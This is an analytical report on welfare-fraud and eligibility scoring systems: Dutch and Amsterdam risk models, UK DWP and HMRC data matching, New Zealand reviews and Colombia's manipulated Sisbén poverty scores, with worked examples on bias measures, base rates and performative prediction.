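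The two routes were partly connected because the office passed risk scores to the staff who screened tips for the fraud team and to joint projects with other agencies. The accounting firm PwC examined this sharing in 2023 and found that it had not led directly to cuts or stopped payments. Less direct effects are harder to trace, so the count of 5,500 may not include some parents whom the score harmed.

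Amnesty International, whose report did much to make the model notorious, calls it a small but important part of the scandal and does not claim that it caused all the harm. Its main charge is racial profiling, which applies even to people whom officials checked but took no further action against. A second parliamentary inquiry agreed in 2024 that the model had led to unequal treatment and stigma. It found that the office had used indicators with no statistical relevance, had not corrected for bias, and had confused the risk of a mistake with the risk of fraud.

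If the office had picked the same number of parents by the size of their allowance instead of using a model, many would probably still have been ruined, because the repayment rule would have been the same. With proportionate repayments and payment plans for everyone, the model would still have discriminated against foreigners and single mothers, but most of them would have faced only a delay and some paperwork.

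The office stopped using the model in November 2019, before any verdict on its fairness, because it was short of staff and moved the checkers to a growing backlog of complaints and objections. It shut the model down permanently in July 2020 because the model did not meet data protection law. A court had halted SyRI, a separate Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, in February 2020, and the city of Amsterdam later tried to build a fair model of its own.

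For its next attempt, the benefits office replaced learning from past cases with fixed signals, such as a rent that changes three times in quick succession, and tested them on 500 rent applications in 2021. The official knows which signal led to the check and tells the applicant.

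## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model

Between 2019 and 2023, the city of Amsterdam developed a machine-learning model called Smart Check to decide which welfare applications needed closer review. Officials wanted to avoid another scandal like the national one over childcare benefits. They chose a model that staff could interpret, tested it for bias, corrected some of the bias, asked outsiders for advice and ran a live pilot. In the pilot, Smart Check flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly better at finding faulty applications. It also made more of its mistakes against women and Dutch citizens, whereas earlier it had made more against men and foreigners. The city cancelled it in November 2023.

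### How Smart Check worked

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and can pass it to the city's investigators, who may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit her home unannounced. Her payments may be delayed in the meantime. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025, first published by MIT Technology Review). The city wanted its Smart Check model to take over the caseworker's first screening, so that it could investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

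Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each fact about the applicant, so staff could see how much each fact raised or lowered the score. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 facts such as previous benefit claims, assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can indicate ethnicity. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators.

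*Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the public Algorithm Register, describes three human checks. One employee decided whether a flagged application needed investigating, another investigated it, and a third made the final decision. Staff also had training and written instructions to guard against automation bias.

Amsterdam's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that included benefit recipients and their advocates, opposed it. The city dropped age and several other variables in response to the council's objections, but in March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment. It argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

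Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected that even if the city made errors equally common among migrants and non-migrants, the model could still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. Bias is harder to detect in these subgroups because they contain fewer people.

### Which mistakes to equalize

Whether a model treats two groups equally depends on how one counts its mistakes. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, published by an investigative newsroom in 2025, gives these figures for the original model:

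| | Dutch citizens | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people with sound applications | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harder on people without Dutch citizenship by the first three measures, but harder on Dutch citizens by the last, because a larger share of the flags on them were mistaken. The city chose to equalize the second measure, the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

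The measures conflict because the base rates differ. The table implies that officials judged about 47 per cent of Dutch citizens' applications in this data to be worth investigating, and about 60 per cent of the others. Suppose a model catches 70 per cent of the true cases in both groups and wrongly flags 30 per cent of everyone else. Its precision for Dutch citizens is

(0.47 × 0.70) / (0.47 × 0.70 + 0.53 × 0.30) = 67 per cent.

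For the others, the same calculation gives 78 per cent. The model makes errors at the same rates in both groups, but a flag on a Dutch citizen is more likely to be wrong because a larger share of Dutch citizens have sound applications. To make the two precisions equal, the city would have to accept different error rates for the two groups.

When base rates differ between two groups, a model that correctly flags some people and wrongly flags others cannot have the same precision and the same error rates for both groups. Lighthouse Reports goes too far in claiming that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another, since a more accurate model could narrow several gaps at once.

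The city's chosen measure could hide unequal treatment of people with sound applications, who made up 53 per cent of Dutch applicants and 40 per cent of non-Dutch applicants. If the model wrongly flagged 15 per cent of all applicants in each group, a Dutch applicant with a sound application would have a 28 per cent chance of being flagged, compared with 38 per cent for a non-Dutch applicant with one. The 53 and 40 per cent figures may also be biased, because they come from past officials' judgements of whose applications looked wrong.

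### Reweighting the training files

In May 2022, city analysts ran the first model on applications from the previous year. Investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30 per cent more likely than citizens to be wrongly flagged, people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one, and men were 14 per cent more likely than women.

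The city also measured its caseworkers' mistakes, which governments rarely do before they introduce such a system. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch citizens more often.

To correct the model's bias against foreigners, analysts changed how much each training file counted. Suppose 200 of 500 files from people with Western nationalities are faulty, and 300 of 500 from people with non-Western nationalities. If each faulty Western file counts as 1.25 files and each faulty non-Western file as 0.83, both groups have about 250 faulty files. The analysts adjust the sound files the other way, so each group also has about 250 of those. In the weighted data, nationality no longer predicts a faulty application, so facts that mostly reflect nationality should have less influence on the score.

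On the test data, the reweighted model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants, and internal tests suggested that it was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. But the city did not try to remove the bias against men, and the difference in precision between Dutch citizens and others grew. Full-time parents had already been more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and reweighting widened that gap. City officials missed this because they had not tested for bias against people with children.

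### The live pilot

The pilot ran from June to August 2023, according to Lighthouse Reports, though the city's own pages list an April start. Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 real applications. It sent more people for investigation than caseworkers had, but the share of investigations that found a problem barely changed. Women were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch citizens were more likely to be wrongly flagged than foreigners.

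Amsterdam's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favourable account. It reports that in the city's final evaluation, the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. Sources also disagree about whether caseworkers screened the same applications as the model during the pilot. Lighthouse Reports says the model had fully replaced them, which would have left the city only earlier caseworker decisions for comparison.

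The account by Lighthouse Reports is better documented, because its journalists published counts of correct and incorrect flags for each group. European privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned the totals. The officials could not exactly reproduce some of their own earlier results, so small differences between groups may not be reliable.

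### Why a score of 0.56 meant so little

More than half of the applications in the training files were labelled "investigation worthy", because they came from people whom officials had already chosen to investigate. Caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of all applicants. If that is close to the true rate, the city trained its model on data with a much higher share of investigation-worthy cases than the applicant pool it was used on, a mismatch called prior shift.

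Take 10,000 applications and a model that catches 70 per cent of true cases and wrongly flags 30 per cent of the rest:

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 7% |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 5,000 | 700 |
| Rightly flagged | 3,500 | 490 |
| Wrongly flagged | 1,500 | 2,790 |
| Total flagged | 5,000 | 3,280 |
| Precision | 70% | 15% |

The model distinguishes sound applications from faulty ones equally well in both columns, but the second column has far more sound applications that it can wrongly flag. It flags 3,280 people, while caseworkers would have flagged about 700.

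Analysts can correct a score for the new base rate by using odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not. If the training files were half true cases, a well-calibrated score of 0.56 meant odds of 0.56/0.44, or 1.27, on those files. At a base rate of 7 per cent, the odds before anyone looks at the application are 0.07/0.93, or 0.075, where in training they were 1. The corrected odds are therefore

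1.27 × 0.075 = 0.096,

which is a probability of about 9 per cent. An application at the threshold looked more likely than not to need investigating, but in the real population about ten out of eleven such applications would not. To find applications with a true 56 per cent chance of needing investigation, the city would have had to raise the threshold to about 0.94.

The 7 per cent is a proxy for the true rate of faulty applications. The true rate may be lower, because more than half of the city's investigations found nothing. At the Participation Council's figure of 3 per cent, a score of 0.56 would mean about a 4 per cent chance that an application was faulty. But the true rate may also be higher, because caseworkers miss some faulty applications. A fall in precision to 15 per cent would have been obvious in the pilot, but investigations found problems about as often as before. This suggests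 that the true rate was above 7 per cent or that the model was more accurate than the one in this example. The city could have measured the true rate by investigating a random sample of applications.

### What a higher threshold would not explain

The ratio of false positives to missed cases was much higher in the pilot than in the earlier tests. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold was too low and that the city could easily have raised it. A higher threshold would have led to fewer needless investigations, but the model would also have missed more faulty applications.

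The change in the direction of the bias is harder to explain. Prior shift alone should have hurt foreigners more, but in the pilot Dutch citizens fared worse. In the earlier example, the model wrongly flagged 15 per cent of each group, which meant, among those with sound applications, 28 per cent of Dutch citizens and 38 per cent of foreigners. If the base rate falls to 7 per cent in both groups and nothing else changes, the model wrongly flags about 26 per cent of all Dutch citizens and 35 per cent of all foreigners.

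Chance may explain some of the difference between men and women. If the pilot included 800 of each, and the model wrongly flagged 120 men and 146 women, the rate for women would be 22 per cent higher. A gap at least that large would appear in about one such pilot in twelve even if the model treated men and women identically. If it wrongly flagged twice as many of each, the same percentage difference would appear by chance only about once in 200 pilots. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on the actual counts, and comparisons between smaller groups are less reliable.

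The labels were also inconsistent. The city admitted that deciding what was "investigation worthy" involved subjective interpretation, so two investigators could disagree about the same missing document. Their decisions affected applicants in the pilot but not in the first test, which may have changed how strictly they judged. If investigators cleared women and Dutch citizens more readily, those groups would appear to be wrongly flagged more often under any method of selection. That would fit both the pilot and the caseworkers' record, but not the model's first test, which showed the opposite bias.

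Reweighting may also have overcorrected. The analysts set the weights using past investigations, and the link between nationality and facts such as assets or address history may have differed among summer 2023 applicants. Nobody has established which of these explanations is right.

### Cancelling the pilot

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination. He and others on the team wanted about another year to test and improve the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot instead, and the city council backed his decision the following April. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

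The pilot served its purpose, since officials found the problem after about 1,600 applications and acted on it instead of expanding the system. But they then returned to screening by caseworkers, which the city's own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch citizens. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process and has postponed it several times. De Zwart suggested that the city build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied for it. A mistake by such a system would more likely lead to an unnecessary letter than to an investigation.

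### Rotterdam and the UK

Rotterdam had taken much less care with its own welfare model, which it used from 2017 to 2021. Lighthouse Reports found that the model used 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. Each year, the city investigated roughly the 1,000 people with the highest scores. About half of the training files were labelled as violations, compared with 21 per cent in a random sample of recipients. This excess could have increased the number of investigations under Amsterdam's fixed threshold, but not in Rotterdam, which investigated the top of a ranked list. The city's own evaluation found the ranking only 50 per cent more accurate than choosing people at random. Age influenced the score most, and younger people scored higher, but the training data included only 52 people under 27, compared with about 880 in a representative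 set. People with poor Dutch were more than twice as likely to be flagged as people who spoke it well. Rotterdam's programmers had written a test for bias, but the city never used it. The city suspended the model after other internal checks found bias that it could not remove.

In 2026, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) was testing machine learning to help select claims for review in Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, staff will still decide every case, and the department will keep some of the selection criteria confidential. The programme is much larger than Amsterdam's. Polish Express' *Inwazyjne kontrole osób na zasiłkach i emerytów. Nowe uprawnienia DWP* cites research by the Administrative Fairness Lab, which found that the department reviews more than a million Universal Credit awards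 a year and gives claimants 14 days to send evidence. Of these reviews, 21 per cent find a wrong payment. If the model raised that to 30 per cent, 700,000 of every million reviews would still be of people who were paid correctly.

The department already uses a learned model to check requests for Universal Credit advances, early payments to new claimants. The department made 1.4 million of these payments in 2024–25, according to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an internal analysis in February 2024 found statistically significant differences in referrals and outcomes for every characteristic it examined, including age, disability and nationality. The analysis did not examine race or sex. The department saw no immediate concern about unfair treatment, partly because a human always makes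 the decision. Human review can prevent a wrongful refusal, but a claimant the model wrongly selects may still have to find documents and wait for the payment.

The department has said that it will consider alternatives if the new trial goes badly. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* reports that automation already helps to choose the claims for review. The reviewed claims are therefore not a random sample, so the department cannot judge the trial by treating the current 21 per cent as the base rate among all claimants. As with the Dutch benefits model, a fair test would include randomly chosen claims for comparison.

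## The UK tax authority's use of travel data to stop child benefit

In the late summer and autumn of 2025, the UK tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), stopped child benefit payments to 23,794 people because airline records suggested they had left the country. About 60 per cent of them turned out to be entitled to the money. HMRC had identified them by matching data, without machine learning. A pilot of the same kind of match a year earlier had produced better results, but HMRC changed the procedure before expanding it.

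Child benefit goes to about 6.9 million families and pays £27.05 a week for the first child and £17.90 for each further one. Parents who move abroad usually lose it, but many don't tell HMRC. HMRC may have no contact with a parent between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday, so it asked the Home Office, the ministry responsible for borders, for passenger records. These come mostly from information that airlines send before departure, according to *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog. The records show who intended to travel, including people who then missed the flight. The Home Office told HMRC that the data could not establish where someone lived and could only be a starting point for enquiries.

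### The 2024 pilot

HMRC ran the pilot from March to December 2024. It sent the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants' records, and the Home Office identified 4,262 people who appeared from airline data to have been abroad for 12 weeks or more. Experienced compliance staff then looked for these people in the payroll tax system, Pay As You Earn, and dropped 527 of them, or 12 per cent, who seemed to have kept a job in the UK. Staff had to use some judgement because a payment in the payroll records might be a pension or a salary from an international employer. Other checks removed 79 more people.

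HMRC opened enquiries into the remaining 3,656 people and suspended their payments immediately. It found 61 per cent of them ineligible, compared with about 50 per cent in its other child benefit checks, and took this as a reason to keep stopping payments before asking questions. But during the pilot, HMRC had stopped payments to 1,411 people who were entitled to them.

### What changed before the rollout

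HMRC had planned to staff the rollout with experienced workers from tax credits, a benefit that was closing. They were not available in time, so HMRC used temporary staff and decided that the payroll check was too complicated for them. It moved the check to the end of the process, after payments had stopped. A minister's answer in UK Parliament's *Child Benefit* (2025) says that HMRC left the check out "in order to streamline the process" and does not mention the staff shortage.

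HMRC also lengthened its letter from six pages to 14, with more than 70 questions, for people who had travelled to the European Economic Area. HMRC had learned in the pilot that it needed more information about people who could keep their benefit abroad under the Brexit withdrawal agreement. But it sent the longer letter to everyone flagged for travel to those countries, including British citizens who had been on holiday, and never tested it on claimants.

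The period covered by the travel search grew from 12 months to five years. HMRC had not planned this and noticed only after the rollout had begun. The data-sharing agreement allowed the longer period, and the Home Office was returning about the same proportion of matches as before, so HMRC saw no sign of a change. With five years of data, a return journey missing from the 2021 records could stop a payment in 2025. HMRC questioned some parents about absences that had ended before the child was born.

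The travel data match largely determined who lost the money, although HMRC says it did not use automated decision-making because staff opened the enquiries and suspended the payments. The checks that remained at the start removed only 5 per cent of the people whose names the Home Office returned, and staff suspended payments before hearing from the claimant.

### Why nobody had to test it again

At a workshop in May 2025, operations staff, analysts and policy staff agreed to move the payroll check and lengthen the letter. They told the auditors they had felt empowered to make such decisions. HMRC had no senior official responsible for the whole scheme and no committee that had to approve the move from pilot to rollout. Nobody formally assessed the risk of stopping payments to people who were still entitled to them.

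The Digital Economy Act, which allowed the two departments to share the data, required a pilot. An outside board led by the Cabinet Office and the Treasury then reviewed the scheme, but considered only whether the data sharing was lawful, necessary and proportionate. HMRC presented the pilot results to the board in April 2025 and asked in June to make the scheme permanent. It received final approval in July without mentioning the changes agreed in May.

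HMRC had to tell the board about variations during the pilot, but it did not have to report later changes to its procedures or repeat the pilot. The board therefore approved a rollout based on results from a procedure that HMRC no longer planned to use. The board says it would expect to hear about major changes, and it now asks departments to declare them every year.

### Comparing the pilot with the rollout

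The auditors compared the two stages by counting every match that HMRC investigated, including people it cleared through payroll records. On this basis, HMRC confirmed 54 per cent as ineligible in the pilot and 38 per cent in the rollout.

| | Pilot | First rollout, as of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by a payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Otherwise confirmed eligible | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
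| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Still open | 0 | 628 (3%) |
| Eligible people whose payments stopped | 1,411 | 14,156 |

If HMRC had skipped the payroll check in the pilot, it would have stopped payments to all 4,183 people. The number of eligible people losing payments would have risen from 1,411 to 1,938, and precision would have fallen from 61 to 54 per cent. The missing check therefore explains why so many more eligible people lost payments, but not the further drop in precision from 54 to 38 per cent, because both of those figures already include the people cleared by payroll records.

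HMRC attributes the drop to its decision, once problems emerged, to let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents. Some ineligible claimants may have got through that way. But some eligible parents may also have been unable to meet the pilot's strict paperwork requirements, in which case 54 per cent was too high. The longer search period probably contributed too, because it gave old gaps in the travel records more chances to produce a false match. Payroll records cleared a larger share of people in the rollout, which fits this explanation, although the later payroll check was also simpler and more generous to claimants. Nobody has measured how much each change contributed.

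HMRC also counts people who never replied as "ineligible". Silence was a reason to act against someone under Robodebt too, but here it is better evidence of ineligibility, though not conclusive, because a parent in the UK would probably notice after several months without payments. By July 2026 HMRC had lowered its count of ineligible claimants by about 300 from its peak, as people asked it to reconsider and sent more evidence.

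### The higher error figures

MPs and newspapers received several different figures over the winter. *'Deeply troubling'*, from The Detail, the Belfast investigative outlet that first exposed the suspensions, reported that 63 per cent of the people targeted were legitimate claimants and that only 4.3 per cent had been found to be claiming incorrectly. In January, *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* (Dunton, 2026) reported that HMRC had restored payments in 71 per cent of cases and found just under 5 per cent non-compliant. GB News' *HMRC slammed for 'egregious error' as 71% wrongly accused* gave 71 per cent as the share of parents falsely accused.

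Some of HMRC's figures were simply wrong. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026) summarizes a letter in which HMRC admitted that it had included people whom it had assessed but never opened an enquiry into. HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), later gave MPs corrected totals for each month:

| | Eligible, as first reported | Eligible, corrected | Ineligible, corrected | Ineligible share of closed cases |
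|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 3,673 | 2,500 | 600 | 19% |
| November 2025 | 14,994 | 10,800 | 1,000 | 8% |
| December 2025 | 17,048 | 12,800 | 1,000 | 8% |
| February 2026 | | 13,700 | 9,600 | 41% |
| July 2026 | | 14,400 | 9,300 | 39% |

The early figures were also misleading because of the order in which cases closed. Parents who were still in the UK telephoned or sent documents, and HMRC cleared many others from payroll records, so most eligible cases closed by December. People who had left tended not to reply, and HMRC closed most of their cases in January and February. The December count of ineligible people was low mainly because HMRC had not yet closed the cases of those who had not replied.

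The November headline figure of 63 per cent was close to the final figure of about 61 per cent, but this was partly luck, because HMRC had overcounted eligible people while thousands of cases were still open. The January figure of 71 per cent was too high, and the claim that only 4 or 5 per cent were ineligible was much less accurate.

The National Audit Office says in its short summary that over 8,000 eligible claimants had their payments suspended without warning. This seems to be an undercount, leaving out the 5,327 people whose payments also stopped before HMRC cleared them through payroll records.

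### Out by air, home by land

The match failed most badly in Northern Ireland. A family could fly out of Belfast, return through Dublin airport and drive home across a land border where nobody recorded their arrival. The Home Office data then showed a departure and no return. HMRC opened enquiries into 826 people in Northern Ireland, and Marks reports that 744 of them, or nine in ten, were eligible. This group was too small to explain the overall result, since excluding it would have raised the share found ineligible by only about one percentage point.

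Jonathan Athow, a senior HMRC official, told MPs that the pilot had probably included only about 140 cases from Northern Ireland, which may have been too few to reveal the problem. This excuse is not very convincing. If those cases had resembled the ones in the rollout, about 126 of the 140 people would have been eligible, compared with about 55 at the pilot's overall rate. Analysts would have noticed that difference if they had counted Northern Ireland separately. The gap in the data was also documented, so officials could have found the problem by asking how people in Northern Ireland travel home from abroad.

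Other errors could happen anywhere. The Detail describes a woman who lost her benefit over a trip to Norway for a wedding, which she had cancelled when the wedding was called off, and another who had missed her flight because she was in intensive care with sepsis. HMRC thought Tina Pearson, a single parent in Yorkshire, had moved to Spain, but she had never been there and had no passport. She thought its letter was a scam until her payment failed to arrive. HMRC restored her benefit a week after she got in touch.

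### Finding and repairing the damage

HMRC opened 200 to 400 new enquiries in most weeks of August and early September. It had opened about 2,000 by mid-September, when it sharply increased the weekly number. It was tracking how many claims were compliant and how much money it had saved, but had no direct measure of how claimants were coping. Calls rose in early October, and by the middle of the month HMRC knew it had a problem. It still opened more than 9,800 enquiries, about 40 per cent of the total, in the two weeks beginning 13 and 20 October.

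HMRC then acted fairly quickly, restoring the payroll check on 29 October and ceasing to open new enquiries at the end of the month. By 14 November it had checked everyone whose payments it had suspended, and it restored and backdated 5,327 payments without asking those parents for anything. It apologized and gave people another four weeks to reply. By the end of December it had completed 93 per cent of the cases it eventually confirmed as eligible, but about 1,000 eligible people were left waiting into 2026.

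Most of the harm was reversible. A family with two children loses about £180 in four weeks at current rates, which HMRC could repay in full, and it already held the payroll records needed to correct many of its mistakes. But backdated payments don't undo the distress or cover the cost of borrowing to replace a missed payment. HMRC had expected eligible people to face only a "small additional administrational burden", and it could not tell the auditors how long they had waited on average for their money. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, an average of about £63.

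HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026 with 50 new enquiries a week. Parents now have a month to reply before HMRC suspends their payments, and another month before it makes a final decision. The initial form is shorter and asks for two kinds of evidence instead of four. Staff check payroll records first and exclude people from Northern Ireland who travelled to Ireland. The travel data now include ferries and the Channel Tunnel.

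By 27 July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650 of them. In almost half of the closed cases, the claimant was ineligible. Marks presents this as an improvement on the first rollout, where the figure was 39 per cent, but it is too early to tell because more than 80 per cent of the new cases were still open. The first rollout's figure rose from 8 to 41 per cent in two months as slower cases closed.

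### HMRC's case for the match

HMRC estimates that error and fraud in child benefit cost £270 million a year, 2 per cent of its spending on the benefit, and unreported moves abroad are one of the main causes. It says the match lets it question fewer than 2 per cent of claimants instead of making everyone regularly prove they still qualify. The auditors agreed that the pilot had worked and urged HMRC to keep trying new methods.

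HMRC used the pilot results to project savings of £366 million over five years and a return of about £14 for every £1 spent, compared with the £3 the government usually expects. HMRC puts the savings from the first rollout at £60 million, less than half of the £128 million it had expected in the first year. The £60 million comes to more than £6,000 for each ineligible claimant, while a family with two children receives about £2,300 a year, so the estimate must include several years of payments. Marks now expects the five-year total to fall below the roughly £350 million announced in the 2024 budget. HMRC may extend the search period again to recover some of the difference, this time with a check for absences that ended before the claim began.

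HMRC was slow to accept that the pilot's results no longer applied. In mid-November 2025, after HMRC had apologized, officials still expected to find about 64 per cent of cases ineligible, according to an internal report quoted in The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*.

### New Zealand's yearly reviews

Under a law passed in 2025, New Zealand requires people on certain benefits to confirm their circumstances at least once every 52 weeks, an approach HMRC wanted to avoid. The Ministry of Social Development sends automated reminders. According to the Otago Daily Times, planners expected more people to reply online, but the ministry received so many paper replies that its staff fell behind. The ministry then suspended payments to some people who had done what it asked.

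A small error in forecasting how people will reply can quickly create a backlog. Suppose 10,000 replies arrive each week, and planners expect 80 per cent of them online and hire enough staff to process 2,500 paper forms a week. If only 60 per cent arrive online, staff receive 4,000 paper forms a week and fall behind by 1,500. After four weeks, 6,000 replies are unrecorded, and an office that suspends everyone with no recorded reply will stop payments to the people who sent them.

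In Parliament, Prime Minister Christopher Luxon said he was confident that delays and errors had not led to wrongful cancellations of main benefits. Social Development Minister Louise Upston also denied at first that the reviews had wrongly cut any main benefits, but when later asked whether the delays had caused any cuts, she answered "Possibly". The ministry has since apologized and repaid the people affected, but it could not say how many there were or how long they had gone without money, because that information was in their individual files.

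## Poverty scores in Colombia and Togo

In the 1990s, Colombia began to ration subsidized health insurance with a poverty score called Sisbén. Officials visited families at home and asked about their housing, schooling and income. A computer program then used a fixed formula, without AI, to turn the answers into a score from 0 for the poorest to 100 for the least poor. In towns and cities, families who scored 47 or below qualified. After local officials learned the formula, far more people began to score just below 47 than just above it.

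A poverty score that ranks households well at first can become less accurate. People may change their answers to qualify, as happened in Colombia, and households become richer or poorer while the government keeps using old records. Researchers measured how much outdated records reduce accuracy in Togo, where the government used machine learning and phone records in 2020 to send cash to poor villagers. The Togo programme is also good evidence that a score can direct aid better than the other methods available to a government.

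### How the formula became known

Colombia doubled its spending on social programmes between 1992 and 1996 and wanted the money to reach the poor. Governments of poorer countries rarely know what people earn, because many of them work informally or grow their own food. Colombia therefore used a proxy means test, a formula that estimates a household's living standard from facts an interviewer can record. The national government supplied the questionnaire and the software, but each municipality decided when to hold the interviews and processed the answers.

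At first, many people thought an interview was enough to qualify, and municipalities held unusually large numbers of interviews around the mayoral elections of 1994 and 1997. Some time after July 1997, the national planning department gave municipal administrators the exact formula for the scores in a presentation and a pamphlet. Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, found that a sharp break in the scores appeared at 47 around the same time.

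Without manipulation, about as many people should score 46 as 48. An earlier working paper by Camacho and Conover (2010) describes the data, 25.8 million records from interviews between 1994 and 2003. They concentrated on about 18 million people in towns and cities, leaving out the richer neighbourhoods. The scores showed no clear break at 47 before 1998, but from then on the gap between the numbers of people scoring just below and just above it grew.

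When Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the answers on file, most matched the recorded scores, so the cheating had mostly involved the answers rather than the final number. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day, listed them all with the same schooling, earnings and possessions, and gave them all a score of 31. Across the country, about 415,000 people had suspiciously similar answers, and 97 per cent of them scored below 47, compared with half of the people in a national survey from 1993.

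Officials could also lower scores without changing a family's answers. The software measured income in multiples of the minimum wage, and at one stage the person entering the data had to type in that year's minimum wage. If the true minimum wage was 200 and someone typed 300, a person earning 200 appeared to earn two-thirds of the minimum. Camacho and Conover found discrepancies in this part of the score in 720 municipalities, though some may have been honest mistakes.

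Politics explains the break at exactly 47 better than the 1999 recession does. The break was larger where the previous mayoral election had been close, but only in interviews from the six months before the next election. Mayors could not serve two terms in a row, but they could help their party or run for another office later. The recession made many Colombians poorer, but it does not explain a break at that exact score, and household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, which had no effect on anyone's benefits, showed none. Families and interviewers may have lied as well, though it is hard to see how they could have produced 45,000 matching records without help from the officials in charge.

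Camacho and Conover roughly estimate that about three million people had false scores between 1994 and 2003, in a country of some 40 million. Three million is about a third of the number who should have qualified according to the household surveys. Camacho and Conover estimate that the false scores cost about 7 per cent of the health and social security budget.

Unlike Robodebt and MiDAS, which took money from people who were entitled to it, the false Sisbén scores gave benefits to people who did not qualify. The harm fell on poor people who could have had more help from the same budget, but nobody can identify them from the records. Some of the three million may have been in need, since the formula was imperfect. Camacho and Conover accept that the cheating would have done some good if it reached such people, but not if it mainly rewarded political connections.

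### When retraining settles down

Economists call this problem Goodhart's law. Once people are rewarded for reaching a number, it becomes a poor guide to what it used to measure, as happened when Chinese officials competed to report record harvests. An agency can collect new data and recalculate its score, but people will then respond to the new score. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) gives conditions under which this process stabilizes.

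Suppose an agency uses a single score, its estimate of the average need that households will report, and pays more aid when the score is higher. Without aid, households would report an average need of 10. With aid, they report an average of

10 + *e* × score,

where *e* measures how strongly their reports respond. The agency starts with a score of zero, and each time it retrains, it sets the score to the latest average.

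| Score after retraining | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 10 | 10 |
| Twice | 15 | 22 |
| Three times | 17.5 | 36.4 |
| Four times | 18.75 | 53.7 |
| Five times | 19.4 | 74.4 |

When *e* is 0.5, each retraining halves the score's distance from 20. At 20, the households report an average of 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20, so further retraining changes nothing. When *e* is 1.2, each increase is 1.2 times as large as the one before, and the score grows without limit.

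Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

*ε* < *γ*/*β*.

Here *ε* is the most that the population's data can shift for each unit of change in the model, like *e* in the example. *γ* and *β* describe the loss function, which measures the model's errors. *γ* is a minimum for how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point, and *β* limits how much its slope can change when the data change. If the agency in the example measures its loss as half the squared error, both equal 1, so retraining settles when *e* is below 1. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of later research, notes that retraining is not guaranteed to settle if any of these conditions fails.

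An agency would struggle to check the condition in advance because it rarely knows how strongly people will respond. The response can also change suddenly, as it did in Colombia when municipal officials received the formula. A fixed cut-off makes the check harder still, since a family at 48 gains a great deal by changing its answers very slightly.

Even a stable score may be bad. Suppose every household's true need is 10. Half of the households always report 10, and the other half add the full value of the score to their reports. The average report is still 10 + 0.5 × score, so retraining leads to the same score of 20, which is twice the true need.

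| | Score of 10 | Score of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest households report | 10 | 10 |
| Other households report | 20 | 30 |
| Average report | 15 | 20 |
| Average squared error | 50 | 100 |

A score of 20 matches the average report, so the agency sees no reason to change it, even though it is 10 away from every household's report and twice the true need. A score of 10 equals everyone's true need and has half the squared error, but an agency that retrains will abandon it because the average report is then 15. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) distinguishes performative stability, as with the score of 20, from performative optimality, as with the score of 10. An optimal model has the lowest expected error on the data that people produce in response to it.

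### Secret formulas and formulas that expect gaming

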